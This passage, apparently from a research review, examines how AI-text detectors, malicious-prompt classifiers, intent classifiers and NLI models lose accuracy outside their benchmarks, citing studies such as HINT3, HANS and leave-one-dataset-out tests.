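|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000, 99.9% | 0.533, 3.4% | 0.785, 34.0% | 0.752, 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931, 52.9% | 0.982, 80.1% | 0.718, 3.8% | 0.787, 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949, 83.2% | 0.551, 3.5% | 0.997, 92.4% | 0.828, 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995, 89.1% | 0.605, 11.9% | 0.920, 4.2% | 0.976, 78.4% |

When detectors were trained on one benchmark and tested on another, they caught less than 40% of the AI-written texts in nine of the 12 pairings. The other three pairings all used IntelLabs as the test set. IntelLabs was easy for detectors trained on other benchmarks, but a detector trained on IntelLabs did barely better than chance on MAGE. The near-perfect score from training and testing on IntelLabs is therefore weak evidence of what the detector learned.

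Training set size mattered less than one might expect. The MIRAGE detector was trained on only 1,000 texts but did better on IntelLabs than the MAGE detector, whose benchmark has 437,000 examples in total.

The detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of the AI-written texts. This can happen because the detection rate depends on the few human texts with the highest scores. Suppose 5% of human texts score higher than every AI-written text, and the rest score lower. The AUROC is then 0.95, but a threshold that flags only 1% of human texts is above the score of every AI-written text, so the detector catches none of them.

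### Confident errors about human writing

To change fewer things at once, Shen and colleagues also kept the language models the same and varied the kind of text. They trained on nine of MAGE's ten kinds and tested on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. The average AUROC fell from 0.982 on MAGE's ordinary test to 0.934, and the detection rate fell from 80.1% to 58.8%. The detection rate ranged from 86.6% on the easiest kind of text to 27.4% on the hardest.

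The detector gave 99.4% of the 10,000 test texts a probability of being AI-written of either at most 5% or at least 95%, but only 69% of these confident predictions were right. Of the about 3,080 wrong ones, 3,019 were human texts given a probability of at least 95%, which is 60.4% of the 5,000 human texts in the test. At the usual threshold of 50%, the detector therefore caught nearly all the AI-written texts but also misclassified most of the human ones.

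As with the intent classifiers, the scores transferred better than the threshold. The AI-written texts still tended to score higher than the human ones, but both groups' scores had moved towards the top of the scale. Even the 58.8% is slightly optimistic, since Shen and colleagues set the threshold using labelled texts from the test domain, and a developer may not have such texts.

However, the detector trained on MAGE caught a larger share of the AI-written texts in HC3 (89.6%) than in MAGE itself. HC3 is a collection of answers to questions by people and by an early version of ChatGPT. It may be easier because its AI-written answers all come from one language model.

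### How much pooling and adaptation recover

An obvious remedy is to train on several sources. For each benchmark in turn, Shen and colleagues pooled data from the other three, and compared the result with the best detector trained on a single other benchmark:

| Benchmark left out | Best pooled detector (AUROC) | Best single-source detector (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| MAGE | 0.610 | 0.605 |
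| FAID | 0.828 | 0.920 |
| MIRAGE | 0.868 | 0.828 |

Pooling training datasets helped on MIRAGE, made little difference on two benchmarks and did worse than training on MIRAGE alone when FAID was the target. The comparison puts pooling at a disadvantage because it uses the best single source, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. Still, no pooled detector scored far above chance on MAGE. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 output did better there, scoring 0.725, probably because MAGE contains text from models of that period.

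Another remedy is to adapt the detector with a few labelled texts from the new source. Shen and colleagues added a small set of adjustable parameters, about 0.7% of the model, and trained them to adapt quickly by treating some of the familiar kinds of text as if they were new. In each round, the program took three small training steps on ten human and ten AI-written texts of one kind and checked the result on other texts of that kind. It then changed the parameters' starting values so that the three steps would work better next time. After 2,000 rounds, it took the same three steps with 20 labelled texts of a kind left out of those rounds.

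Adapting the detector raised the average detection rate within MAGE from 58.8% to 62.5%. Averaging the probabilities of the original and adapted detectors, with more weight on the original when it was more confident, raised the rate to 69.0%. This recovered about half of the drop from the 80.1% on the ordinary test. The rate improved on nine of the ten kinds of text. Shen and colleagues chose this weighting after comparing several on the same test data, so the reported gain may be slightly too high.

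The combination doesn't remove the confident false positives. If the original detector gives a text a probability *p*, its weight is 2|*p* − 0.5|. At a *p* of 0.95 the weight is 0.9, so the combined probability is at least 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, whatever the adapted detector's output. A threshold of 50% would still flag all 3,019 of the human texts. The combination does improve the order of the texts near the top of the scale, but using that improvement requires a new threshold.

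When Shen and colleagues adapted the MAGE detector to HC3 with 5, 10, 20 or 50 labelled texts of each class, the detection rate stayed between 86% and 88%, slightly below the 89.6% without adaptation. They infer that the benefit within MAGE came mainly from the rehearsal. But more extensive training on the new source can help a great deal. On FAID, a detector that sorted academic texts into human, AI-written and collaborative classified 72.7% of essays from an English-language exam correctly. After further fine-tuning on a separate set of labelled essays, it classified 91.5% correctly, close to its 93.7% on academic texts.

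### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Testing every pair of datasets becomes unwieldy when there are many. A leave-one-dataset-out test instead trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this test to classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. He collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged the smallest dataset into a closely related one, leaving 17 for the test.

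Fomin ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, and took its *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally, from the final layer at the end of the user's message. He then trained a logistic regression classifier, which gives each of these 4,096 numbers a weight. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and test data, the AUROC was 0.996. When he instead held out each dataset in turn for testing and pooled the results, it was 0.912. The chance that a random malicious prompt scored below a random benign one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With activations from three other language models, the AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165, although all three had scored above 0.99 in cross-validation.

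Six of the datasets came with their own test sets, which allows a comparison for each:

| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

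The two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset, so they could differ by chance. The deepset test has only 116 prompts, which makes its small gap uninformative, but the gaps of 17 to 25 points on the first four datasets are far too large to be chance. A developer could not have predicted from the high scores in the third column which of these classifiers would transfer well and which badly. Results also depended on the language model in ways that are hard to predict. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier caught 98.9% of the prompts in the InjecAgent dataset, but with activations from Qwen-3.5-2B it caught none.

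A leave-one-dataset-out test can still be too easy if one of the remaining datasets closely resembles the one left out. Fomin checked this by leaving out whole categories of malicious prompts. Accuracy on the two datasets of directly harmful requests was 71.1% when he left out one at a time and 44.6% when he left out both. He also found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them benign. These duplicates stay in the training data when one dataset is left out, so they would tend to inflate the results.

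### Recognising the dataset instead of the danger

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. A classifier that could recognise where a prompt came from could label every prompt in those 11 datasets correctly without detecting malice. The other six also have uneven proportions of malicious and benign prompts. A program that gave every prompt the more common label in its dataset would be right about 90% of the time across the whole collection. The real classifier averaged 81.8% on datasets it was not trained on.

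Fomin trained another logistic regression on the same activations to predict which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. With a different encoding of the activations, designed so that each number stands for a single interpretable feature, it was right 96.6% of the time.

Single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap, however. On five of the six mixed datasets, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was left out of training. (Fomin excluded the sixth because 95% of its prompts are malicious.) Fomin appears to have left the single-class datasets out of this average but not out of the training data, so they may still have influenced what the classifier learned.

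Pooling may also explain part of the drop in AUC. The 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales may not match, so a benign prompt from one dataset can outrank a malicious prompt from another even if each classifier ranks its own dataset well. The best threshold did vary widely between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. But the AUC within the mixed datasets also varied, from 0.655 to 0.994, so the ranking is poor on some of them.

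To see which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight *w_j* in the full classifier with its weight *w_j*^(−*i*) after leaving out dataset *i*:

*r_j* = min over *i* of *w_j*^(−*i*) / *w_j*

An *r_j* near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. If *r_j* is 0.5 or less, the feature loses at least half its weight when one particular dataset is left out. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts, though the share ranges from 14% to 56% with stricter or looser cut-offs. Removing all 14 changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

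He then tried seven fixes, most of them standard ways to make a classifier depend less on the source of its data. All were on Llama-3.1-8B except the last, which was on Google's Gemma-3-27B:

| Fix | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
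| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of malicious prompt | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the 22 features identified as shortcuts to zero | +0.7 |

None of the methods came close to closing the gap. Fomin did not tune them exhaustively, and the first gave unstable results, so better versions may exist.

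Removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset was the most informative failure. It produced a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset and a loss of 34.4 points on another, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious. If all the prompts about a subject come from a single malicious dataset, the subject is a clue to the source but may also be a real sign of danger, and nothing in the training data separates the two.

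### Several changes at once

In most of these tests, wording, topics, labelling rules and the proportions of each label changed together. Labelling rules vary somewhat even in AI-text detection. MIRAGE counts a human text as machine-generated after a language model has polished it, while FAID has a separate category for collaborative texts.

The proportions of in-scope and out-of-scope messages in a test can change the size of an accuracy drop even if the classifier handles each kind of message as before. Out-of-scope messages make up 70% of each CLINC14-COV test, and the Mahalanobis method's accuracy fell by about 8 points there. If they had made up only 10%, the same rate of new errors on in-scope messages would have lowered accuracy by about 25 points. F1 for the in-scope intents is less affected by the proportions, but it also depends on how many out-of-scope messages the classifier wrongly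 accepts.

Test sets that change one factor at a time can narrow down the cause of a drop in accuracy. FAID has one test set with the same kinds of academic text as the training data but new language models, and another with the same models but exam essays. Shen and colleagues' detector lost only one point of accuracy with the new language models, but 21 on the exam essays. The kind of text was therefore a much bigger problem than the choice of language model. The essays also had different human authors, topics and lengths from the theses and abstracts in the training data, any of which could have contributed to the drop.

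## Evidence from real user messages

Real users can write very differently from the paid writers who produced most standard intent datasets. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) compared a month of queries from a shopping site's search box with queries people wrote on request. Of the real queries, 47.3% had one or two words, compared with 0.4% of the requested ones. A classifier that failed on every one- or two-word query and got all the others right would score 99.6% on the requested queries and 52.7% on the real ones.

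Matching the frequency of topics in real questions can also make a test easier. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) describes a search assistant whose prospective users mostly asked about a few administrative matters, such as exam deadlines. A program that returned the same five pages for every question scored 0.545 on their questions, but only 0.233 on synthetic questions spread over the whole collection.

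Both of these are search systems. For intent classification, the best-known public test on real messages is HINT3, from 2020.

### Three live chatbots

Arora and colleagues worked at Haptik, which builds chatbots for other businesses. For each of three chatbots, domain experts studied past queries and wrote training queries to imitate real users. The test messages were the first messages users sent to the live chatbots over 15 days. The researchers compared Google's Dialogflow, Microsoft's LUIS, the open-source Rasa, Haptik's own product and a fine-tuned BERT.

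| | SOFMattress | Curekart | Powerplay11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Mattresses | Fitness supplements | Online gaming |
| Intents | 21 | 28 | 59 |
| Training queries | 328 | 600 | 471 |
| In-scope test messages | 231 | 452 | 275 |
| Out-of-scope test messages | 166 | 539 | 708 |
| BERT's in-scope accuracy | 73.5% | 83.6% | 58.5% |
| Best in-scope accuracy | 73.5% (BERT) | 84.0% (Rasa) | 66.5% (Haptik) |

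For these accuracies, the systems rejected a message as out of scope only if their confidence was below 0.1, so rejections can hardly have lowered the scores. By comparison, BERT scores over 96% on CLINC150's in-scope messages. About 60% of the HINT3 test messages were out of scope, compared with 18% in CLINC150's test set, partly because HINT3's annotators put messages in non-Latin scripts or mixed languages in that category.

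### Whether shortcuts explain the low scores

Arora and colleagues conclude that the systems had learned unintended patterns in the training data. To test this, they used another language model to find training queries within an intent that meant the same thing, and removed the near-duplicates. They argue that a system that understood the queries should lose almost no accuracy. BERT's accuracy fell by 16.4 points on SOFMattress, 5.5 on Powerplay11 and 1.3 on Curekart.

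However, this also removed 45% of the training queries for SOFMattress and Powerplay11 and 31% for Curekart. Classifiers usually get worse with fewer examples, whichever ones are removed. Removing the same number at random would have separated the two effects, but Arora and colleagues don't report doing so. The Curekart result is also close to what they would expect from a system that did understand.

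The paper also lists messages that all four chatbot platforms got wrong. One user asked "Trail option are there", meaning the mattress company's 100-night trial. Three platforms chose the intent for cash on delivery, whose training queries include "Can I get COD option?" They probably relied on the word "option" because "trial", the more useful word, was misspelled. Another user wrote "20 % discount available on emi", where EMI means payment in monthly instalments. The correct label was "offers", but all four platforms chose the instalment intent, probably because of the word "emi". A human reader might have made the same choice, since the message is about both discounts and instalments.

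In a third message, a user asked how the company would deliver during a lockdown. The platforms should have rejected it, but all four chose the intent for checking whether the company delivers to a postcode, probably because of the shared word "deliver". Nobody writing training queries before the pandemic would have thought of lockdowns.

Shared words make these explanations plausible but don't prove them. To test whether "option" caused the first error, someone would have to change only that word and see whether the prediction changed.

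### How much the small training sets matter

HINT3 has an average of only 8 to 21 training queries per intent, compared with 100 in CLINC150. Qi, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Commercial Intent Detection Services with Practice-Driven Evaluations*, provide a useful comparison, because they trained BERT on reduced versions of three standard datasets:

| Dataset | 5 examples per intent | 30 per intent | Full training set |
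|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 83.8% | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| HWU64 | 70.1% | 87.5% | 91.6% |
| BANKING77 | 68.3% | 88.9% | 93.3% |

BERT scores 83.6% on Curekart, which has about 21 training queries per intent, and 73.5% on SOFMattress, which has about 16. Both scores are in the range expected from the results on HWU64 and BANKING77. Its 58.5% on Powerplay11, which has 8 queries per intent, is about 10 points below the lowest score in the table. The comparison is rough because some HINT3 intents have far fewer queries than the average. Even so, most of the contrast between HINT3 and CLINC150 could disappear if their training sets were equally small.

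Qi and colleagues worked at IBM and mainly wanted to compare IBM's Watson Assistant with the systems in HINT3. They copied the other scores from Arora and colleagues because most providers' terms of use prohibit benchmarking. The improved version of Watson averaged 73.8% over the three chatbots, compared with 73.0% for Haptik and 71.9% for BERT. A lead of 0.8 points on fewer than 1,000 messages could easily be due to chance, and each paper comes from a company that sells one of the leading systems. The comparison is more useful as evidence that Watson, another vendor's product, also scored far below 90%.

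They also tested difficult messages from the standard benchmarks, choosing the five test messages for each intent that shared the least vocabulary with the training data. With full training sets, BERT scored 87.6% on these messages in CLINC150 and 81.7% in BANKING77. The 750 difficult messages in CLINC150 account for about 93 of BERT's 144 errors, so its error rate on the other 3,750 was about 1.4%. Accuracy would therefore fall if real users sent a larger share of these difficult messages.

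### Unclear labels

HINT3's annotators agreed on 75.8% of the labels for SOFMattress, 80.0% for Curekart and 73.4% for Powerplay11. Some intents still overlapped after Arora and colleagues had merged the most similar ones. If two people labelled each message and an expert settled each conflict in favour of one of them, the average annotator would match the final labels on about 88%, 90% and 87% of messages, respectively. These figures include out-of-scope messages, so they aren't a strict ceiling for in-scope accuracy, but they are a fairer standard than 100%. BERT scored 6 points below them on Curekart and 28 points below on Powerplay11.

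Real messages with clearer labels can produce much higher scores. In *From Synthetic to Native*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained and tested classifiers on customer-service messages to a delivery company. Fine-tuned models classified 91% to 94% of messages correctly across 17 intents, and annotators agreed on 95% of a double-checked sample. But the researchers had kept only about 30,000 of some 600,000 records. Those they dropped included messages without a clear intent and messages on which the annotators could not reach a consensus. This filtering would have removed many of the cases that made HINT3 difficult.

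He and colleagues also compared real messages in Chinese, Indonesian and Thai with machine translations, which tend to be cleaner. For the six models tested on 17 intents without hierarchical labels, accuracy was only 0.3 to 3.3 points higher on the translations, although the paper says that translated tests substantially overestimate performance. On a broader set of 13 intents, accuracy was higher on the real messages in two comparisons. He and colleagues had translated only messages that two large language models had classified correctly, which gave the translations an unfair advantage. Natural wording alone therefore made little difference to these classifiers, which had learned from real messages in other languages.

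Labels may also explain a low score in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026). Basu used SetFit, which fine-tunes a sentence encoder on a few examples per class. With eight examples per class, it scored 91.1% on eight intents from MASSIVE but 55.3% on 20 classes of requests collected from assistants and other tools. The number of classes can't be the whole reason, since SetFit scored 85.9% on CLINC150's 150 intents. The 20 classes were very broad, with both "find a recipe" and "get directions" counting as web searches, and Basu assigned all the labels alone.

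In-scope accuracy on HINT3 hardly changed between 2020 and 2025. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) combined a small BERT-like classifier with an 8-billion-parameter language model that handled the uncertain cases. Their system classified 75.9%, 83.0% and 55.7% of the in-scope messages correctly, close to BERT's scores from 2020. It was better overall because it also rejected between 74% and 84% of the out-of-scope messages. If unclear intents caused many of the errors, we would expect this lack of progress on in-scope messages.

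### New clients and new channels

A cleaner test uses real messages for both training and testing and changes only where they come from. Narotamo, Aparício and colleagues (2023) report such a test in *Intent Detection at Scale*, using data from Zendesk, whose clients are businesses that use its software to handle customer requests, or tickets. They trained a multilingual encoder to classify tickets into 683 intents. Accuracy was 63.3% on new tickets from clients in the training data, and 45.0% when they left a few clients out of training and tested on those clients' tickets.

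This 18-point drop is better evidence of poor generalisation than HINT3's low scores, because the training set was large and a change in labelling rules is a less likely cause. The company's own experts had mapped the tickets to intents for all clients. But a few clients may have had harder tickets. Moving some of their tickets into the training data, as Geva and colleagues did with crowd workers' items, would have helped to check this.

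Narotamo and colleagues also gave the model a list of the intents each client usually received. With some noise added to the lists during training, accuracy rose to 65.1% for known clients and 45.9% for new ones. The lists therefore helped somewhat, but accuracy was still 19.2 percentage points lower for new clients.

*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024), which shares its first author with HINT3, reports a similar test at Amazon. The training set had 683 queries for a shopping assistant, covering 13 intents. The test sets were real queries to the assistant and questions from a question-and-answer forum with the same list of intents. The better of two SetFit classifiers had an F1 score of 62.5 on the assistant's queries and 45.9 on the forum questions. Claude 3 Haiku, which was given examples only in its prompt, fell from 71.5 to 61.9. The two test sets had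 similar proportions of out-of-scope messages, so those messages can't explain much of either drop.

The researchers took SetFit's larger drop as a sign that smaller models generalise less well. However, all seven language models they tested also did worse on the forum questions, and Mistral 7B's score fell from 62.4 to 45.3, slightly more than SetFit's. Since nobody had fine-tuned Mistral on the assistant's queries, part of SetFit's drop probably came from the forum questions being harder or fitting the intents less well. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing the two sources.

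### When the ranking of methods changes

A drop that affected all classifiers equally would still let a developer choose the best one from a benchmark. Brisson, Segarra and Smits (2026), in *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course*, found a case where the order changed. Their assistant sorted students' questions about database design by whether they wanted, for example, a definition, an explanation or a comparison. The instructor wrote 96 synthetic questions, and 24 students supplied 195 real ones over three weeks. The table gives F1 scores averaged over four intents:

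| Method | Synthetic questions | Real questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns | 65.6 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.2 | 80.6 |
| Mistral Small | 52.7 | 53.8 |
| OpenRouter's free models | 43.3 | 66.9 |

The method that lost first place was a list of words and phrases with hand-set weights. Its overall score hardly fell, but it found only 9% of requests for explanations, the most common intent among the students, because it recognised little beyond standard phrasings. Nobody tested a supervised classifier, so the result is evidence about choosing between methods on synthetic data, and only indirect evidence about shortcuts learned in training.

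Parts of the new ranking are also uncertain. Gemini's lead over the patterns on the real questions was statistically significant, but the patterns' lead on the synthetic ones was not. Brisson and colleagues left one intent out of the averages because it had only four real questions, yet they kept another with four, which makes up a quarter of each score. When they instead required both the intent and the database concept to be right, Gemini led on both sets and the patterns came last on the synthetic questions.

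A classifier can also do poorly on real messages for reasons unrelated to the move from synthetic data. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) trained classifiers to predict which search method would suit each query to the Danish National Encyclopedia. The best classifier sent over 90% of 5,000 real queries to the most expensive method, in which a language model writes a hypothetical answer that is then used for the search. Ordinary search found sources for 72.2% of a separate sample of real queries, so many of the language model calls were probably unnecessary.

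When Hussain and Nielbo retrained the classifier only on real queries, it still avoided the language model for just 13.4% of them, so covariate shift from the mostly synthetic training data doesn't seem to explain the problem. They conclude that whether a query needs help depends on what is in the encyclopedia's index, which can't be determined from the query's wording. More realistic training queries would not add that information.

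### The limits of observing deployed systems

Only messages from users have both the wording and the frequencies of the messages a deployed classifier will receive. But researchers usually can't control how these messages differ from the training data, and other researchers often can't see the messages. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) relies mainly on public benchmarks because realistic logs are confidential and generally unavailable. Zendesk could not release its tickets. Zaera and colleagues also tested their system on 6,492 private messages from a deployed assistant with 42 intents. A version that sent every message to the language model classified 85.6% of the in-scope messages correctly, but only about half of the messages it rejected were out of scope. Nobody outside the company can check how many of these errors came from doubtful labels.

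The way people check a deployed system can also change the score. *AI Appeals Processor* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes software that sorts letters from Russian citizens into complaints, applications and proposals. The classifier scored 78% on 1,500 held-out letters with expert-verified labels. In a later audit of live letters, operators judged more than 95% of its classifications correct. The model had been retrained on operator-confirmed labels, and the live letters may have been easier. The operators could also see the software's answer when they judged it, which probably made them more likely to agree. When operators had labelled the 1,500 test letters themselves, they matched the experts only 67% of the time.

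Beskorovainyi, who led development of the commercial product, warns that the two scores are not comparable. In nearly half of its test errors, the classifier confused complaints and applications, whose legal definitions overlap. An operator auditing a letter that fits both definitions could reasonably approve either label, while the held-out test would count one of them as wrong.

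## Tests written to expose a suspected shortcut

Errors on real messages, such as those in HINT3, can suggest that a classifier uses a shortcut without proving it. Some researchers instead guess which shortcut a classifier relies on, then write test items on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Much of this work concerns natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier receives two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and labels the relation between them. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither. The standard training sets are SNLI (2015) and MNLI (2018).

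### Guessing the label from the second sentence

To build SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers' writing habits often revealed the label. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. The entailed hypothesis refers to them as "at least three people", the neutral one adds that she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction contains the word "not". Across both datasets, vague words such as "some" suggested entailment, added reasons suggested a neutral hypothesis, and words such as "nobody" and "never" suggested contradiction.

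The instructions may have caused some of these habits. SNLI's guidelines showed workers a premise about two dogs in a field and the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors." Both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

Gururangan and colleagues then trained fastText, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone:

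| Test set | Hypothesis only | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 52.3% | 35.2% |

Nobody can tell whether one sentence follows from another without seeing both, so fastText's gain over the baseline in the last column must come from cues in the hypotheses, the only sentences it saw. This shows that the cues exist, but not that classifiers with access to both sentences rely on them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into those that fastText got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). DIIN, the best of the three NLI classifiers they tested, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

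They concluded that such classifiers rely heavily on the cues. The gap may overstate this reliance, because mislabelled and ambiguous items are probably more common in the hard set. A classifier that used only fastText's cues would also have scored close to zero on the hard items, so DIIN must have made considerable use of the premise.

New datasets can still contain shortcuts. For *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, the researchers guessed each label only from how many words the two sentences shared. The guesses were right for 57.0% of the items before filtering and 39.7% of the hardest set after filtering.

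### HANS and the word-overlap rule

Workers also seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A classifier could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test designed to detect this shortcut. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it.

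The MNLI training set has 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. The 261 exceptions are 0.07% of the training set. If they are equally rare in the development set of 9,815 items, which researchers use for testing, six or seven items there break the rule. A classifier that got all of them wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

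HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from 30 templates. Besides general word overlap, it tests two narrower versions of the rule. In the subsequence version, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as with "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". In the constituent version, it is a complete grammatical unit, as with "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", so random guessing scores 50%. BERT scored 84% on MNLI and the following on HANS:

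| Version of the rule | Pairs where the rule is right | Pairs where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Three older classifiers did even worse on most of the pairs where the rule is wrong, and none exceeded 11% on any of the rule's three versions. HANS is also harder than MNLI for people. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, though three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so they don't seem to have followed the rule.

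A classifier that answered "entailment" to any short, odd sentence pair would score much the same on HANS as BERT does. HANS can't rule out that BERT is doing this, because every hypothesis in it overlaps fully with its premise. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) changed the overlap itself, using GPT-4o to rewrite MNLI pairs with the overlap removed but the logical relation kept. Both BERT and RoBERTa then gave "entailment" a lower probability, and the drop was statistically significant. Some of the drop may come from imperfect rewriting, since a human reviewer found that 5 of 50 rewritten NLI pairs did not clearly keep their label.

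Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, changed the training data instead. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, on synthetic pairs in which every entailed hypothesis overlapped fully with its premise and no other hypothesis did. Accuracy on the HANS pairs that break the word-overlap rule fell towards zero. The two experiments suggest that classifiers can learn this rule and that it affects their answers.

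BERT can also learn the exceptions. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training set, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% in every HANS category. It may partly have learned the templates, because when the added pairs included no passive sentences that broke the rule, it scored 0% on such sentences.

### A hundred classifiers with nearly the same score

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), the researchers fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run used the same pretrained parameters and the same training data. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples. The HANS rows below cover only pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer:

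| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, word overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The spread was even wider on some individual templates. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On MNLI, by contrast, two classifiers agreed on 93.1% of the items on average. All 100 classifiers were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 items, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

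This experiment is the most direct evidence that classifiers can get similar benchmark scores but generalise differently. All 100 classifiers had the same architecture, training data and test items, so these can't explain the 50-point spread on word overlap. A developer who looked only at MNLI would have seen a difference of at most 1.2 points. The experiment is also a clear case of underspecification.

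An score of 84% on MNLI is well below the ceiling, so a benchmark can have this problem before it is saturated. Even the best runs reached only 55% on the task, barely better than guessing. No run exceeded 4% on passive sentences that break the rule, which suggests that retraining with another random seed would not fix every weakness.

Later work suggests that the better and worse runs found different kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 study that grouped the 100 classifiers by whether a path of low training loss connected their parameters. The groups were essentially the same as those based on word-overlap scores in HANS.

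### Small edits to existing texts

HANS uses artificial sentences. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) instead uses real test items that experts edited in small ways, usually changing the correct answer. The edited versions of an item form its *contrast set*.

In PERSPECTRUM, one of the ten datasets, a classifier must decide whether a statement argues for or against a claim. In one example, the original claim is that uniforms should be worn at school, and the statement is that uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are supposed to eliminate. The correct label is "against". Changing "worn" to "banned" in the claim changes the correct label to "for". The statement stays the same, so a classifier that relied on its negative tone would give both versions the same label.

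The results for three of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Classifier | Original test | Edited items | All versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | RoBERTa | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |

The last column gives the share of items for which the classifier labelled the original and all its edited versions correctly. Each IMDb review has one edited version, and the label is either positive or negative. BERT's error rates of 6.2% and 15.8% add up to 22.0%, almost the same as the share of pairs with at least one error (22.2%), so it hardly ever got both versions wrong. In about a fifth of the pairs, it must have given both reviews the same label even though the edit had reversed the sentiment.

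People found the edited reviews about as easy as the originals, scoring 93.9% on the edits and 94.3% on the originals. But on Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so harder questions may account for nearly half of the model's drop. The 4.6-point drop on PERSPECTRUM could be due to chance, because the dataset has only 217 edited items.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that borrows from software testing. Developers list the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, and write tests for each. Some tests use simple sentences with known labels. Others edit a text in a way that should leave the model's answer unchanged or move it in a known direction, so they don't need labelled data.

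Replacing "San Jose" with "Denver" in a tweet to an airline should not change its sentiment. Place-name swaps like this changed the prediction of Google's commercial sentiment classifier for 20.8% of tweets, and that of a fine-tuned RoBERTa for 6.4%.

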